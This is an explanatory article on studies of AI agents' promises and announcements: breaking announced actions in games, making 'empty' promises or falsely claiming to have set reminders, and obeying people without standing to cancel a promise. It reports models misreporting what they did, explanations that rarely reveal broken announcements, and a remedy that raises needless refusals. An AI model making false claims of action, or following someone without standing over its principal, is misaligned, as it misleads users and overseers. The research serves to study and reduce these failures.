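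Even a win-win deviation can make announcements less useful. In the volunteering game, a player who doesn't volunteer gains $1 if somebody else does, but all the players lose $5 if nobody does. Suppose two players have announced that they will volunteer. If one backs out, the deviation is classified as win-win on the assumption that the other will still volunteer. But if both back out because they expect the other to volunteer, everyone loses $5. Similarly, two robots might each cancel a delivery because the other has promised to make it.

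Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements, from 1 for no mention of the announcement to 5 for strategic reasoning about it. For most models, most explanations scored low. The prompt had asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have taken the announcement into account without mentioning it. Either way, a hospital that searched a robot's explanations for phrases like "break my promise" would miss most broken announcements, so it would do better to compare the robot's announcements with its actions.

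### Promises an agent has no means to keep

In the games, the agent could always have done what it announced. *Empty Commitments* examines promises that the agent has no means to keep. Suppose a nurse asks a ward chatbot to tell her when the robot sets off, and it replies that it will. If the chatbot runs only when somebody writes to it, it can't message her first, so the promise is empty when made. An engineer can detect this by comparing the reply with the chatbot's tools, without waiting to see whether the message arrives.

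A promise can be empty in three ways:

- The agent lacks a tool or a memory, for example if it promises an email but has no access to email.
- The agent will not be running when the time comes.
- The promise depends on somebody else, as in "a colleague will call you back", and the agent has no way to pass on the request.

The study used 293 requests for things like reminders, callbacks and remembering a preference for next time. Four small models with publicly available weights received no tools and no information about when they would run. They failed in 45.9% of their responses, making an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely claiming to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, failed in 4.4%. It also judged all the responses, including its own, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

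The 45.9% failure rate is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use. People who checked a sample found that the automatic labels counted some acceptable replies as failures, and the rate was 31.5% on the most cautious count. Also, more than half the requests were written from templates for the study. On requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands, 26.2% of responses failed.

Giving the small models a scheduler lowered the failure rate to 14.8%, but some still said "I'll remind you at 9 am" without using it. The study compared three remedies. The table gives approximate failure rates and, in the last column, the rise in refusals of requests the scheduler could have handled.

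| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Rise in needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 15% | – |
| Telling the model when it runs and what it can do | 25% | 15% | 2 points |
| Also telling it to use the right tool or decline | 5% | 10% | 9 points |
| Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones | 3% | 2% | 1 point |

Rewriting works best, but only because it removes promises that the agent can't keep or hasn't arranged to keep. The nurse gets an honest answer but still has no reminder. A specification based on promises should therefore include a matching tool for each promise, and the software should send each promise only after checking that the agent has used the tool. For the noon delivery, the agent would add the order to the robot's task list before messaging the nurse.

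### Who may release the agent?

An agent can also go wrong after making a promise it can keep. In an example from *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Alice asks an assistant in a group chat to book a room once the agenda is final. The assistant promises to do so, and then a colleague writes "don't book it".

Whether the assistant should obey depends on the colleague's standing, meaning the power to release the assistant from this particular promise. Alice has standing, and so does anyone she names or anyone the organisation's policy authorises, much as in Singh's account of release. Standing doesn't depend on rank, so a junior colleague whom Alice has asked to decide about her booking has it, while a manager who outranks her may not. A chain of command that ranks instructions by source doesn't determine whether the colleague has standing, because Alice and her colleague are both users.

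The study put six models through 1,440 scripted conversations that varied who cancelled and how. Models made two opposite errors. When Alice herself cancelled and the organisation had no written policy, the small Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69% of runs, though it had usually acknowledged the cancellation a few messages earlier. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague with no standing to cancel told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of such runs. Forgetting accounts for some of these failures, since Qwen3.8-27B also failed to act in 31% of runs in which nobody had cancelled.

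Rank mattered most when the message was vague. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 86% of runs when Alice's manager hinted that the room wasn't needed, but in only 22% when a colleague of equal rank gave the same hint. Most models also let a bystander revive a promise. When a colleague wrote "go ahead with it after all" after Alice had cancelled, five of the six models obeyed in at least 67% of runs. An agent that made the same mistake in a hospital could bring a patient a medicine that the doctor had stopped.

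A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise made the larger models much more accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, by a standard that also required it to tell Alice when somebody she had named cancelled. Even with the policy, Qwen3.5-9B still ignored Alice's own cancellation, because it lost track of whether it still owed her anything. Giving models a note that named only the creditor made this error more common in three of the four models that had a serious problem with it, probably because the note still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it.

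The models did better when they recorded each promise and any change to it in a ledger. In 53% of runs without a policy, Gemma-4-12B carried out promises that somebody with standing had cancelled, and the ledger reduced this to 4%. But the models also recorded cancellations by people without standing as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, depending on the model. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, was 83% accurate with both the ledger and the policy, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

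The ledger records commitments, and the policy is a rule that applies to everyone in the chat, whether or not they agreed to it. A hospital robot would need both. Its ledger should show that it owes the nurse the noon delivery and whether she has cancelled it, and the hospital's policy should specify who else may cancel or revive the delivery.
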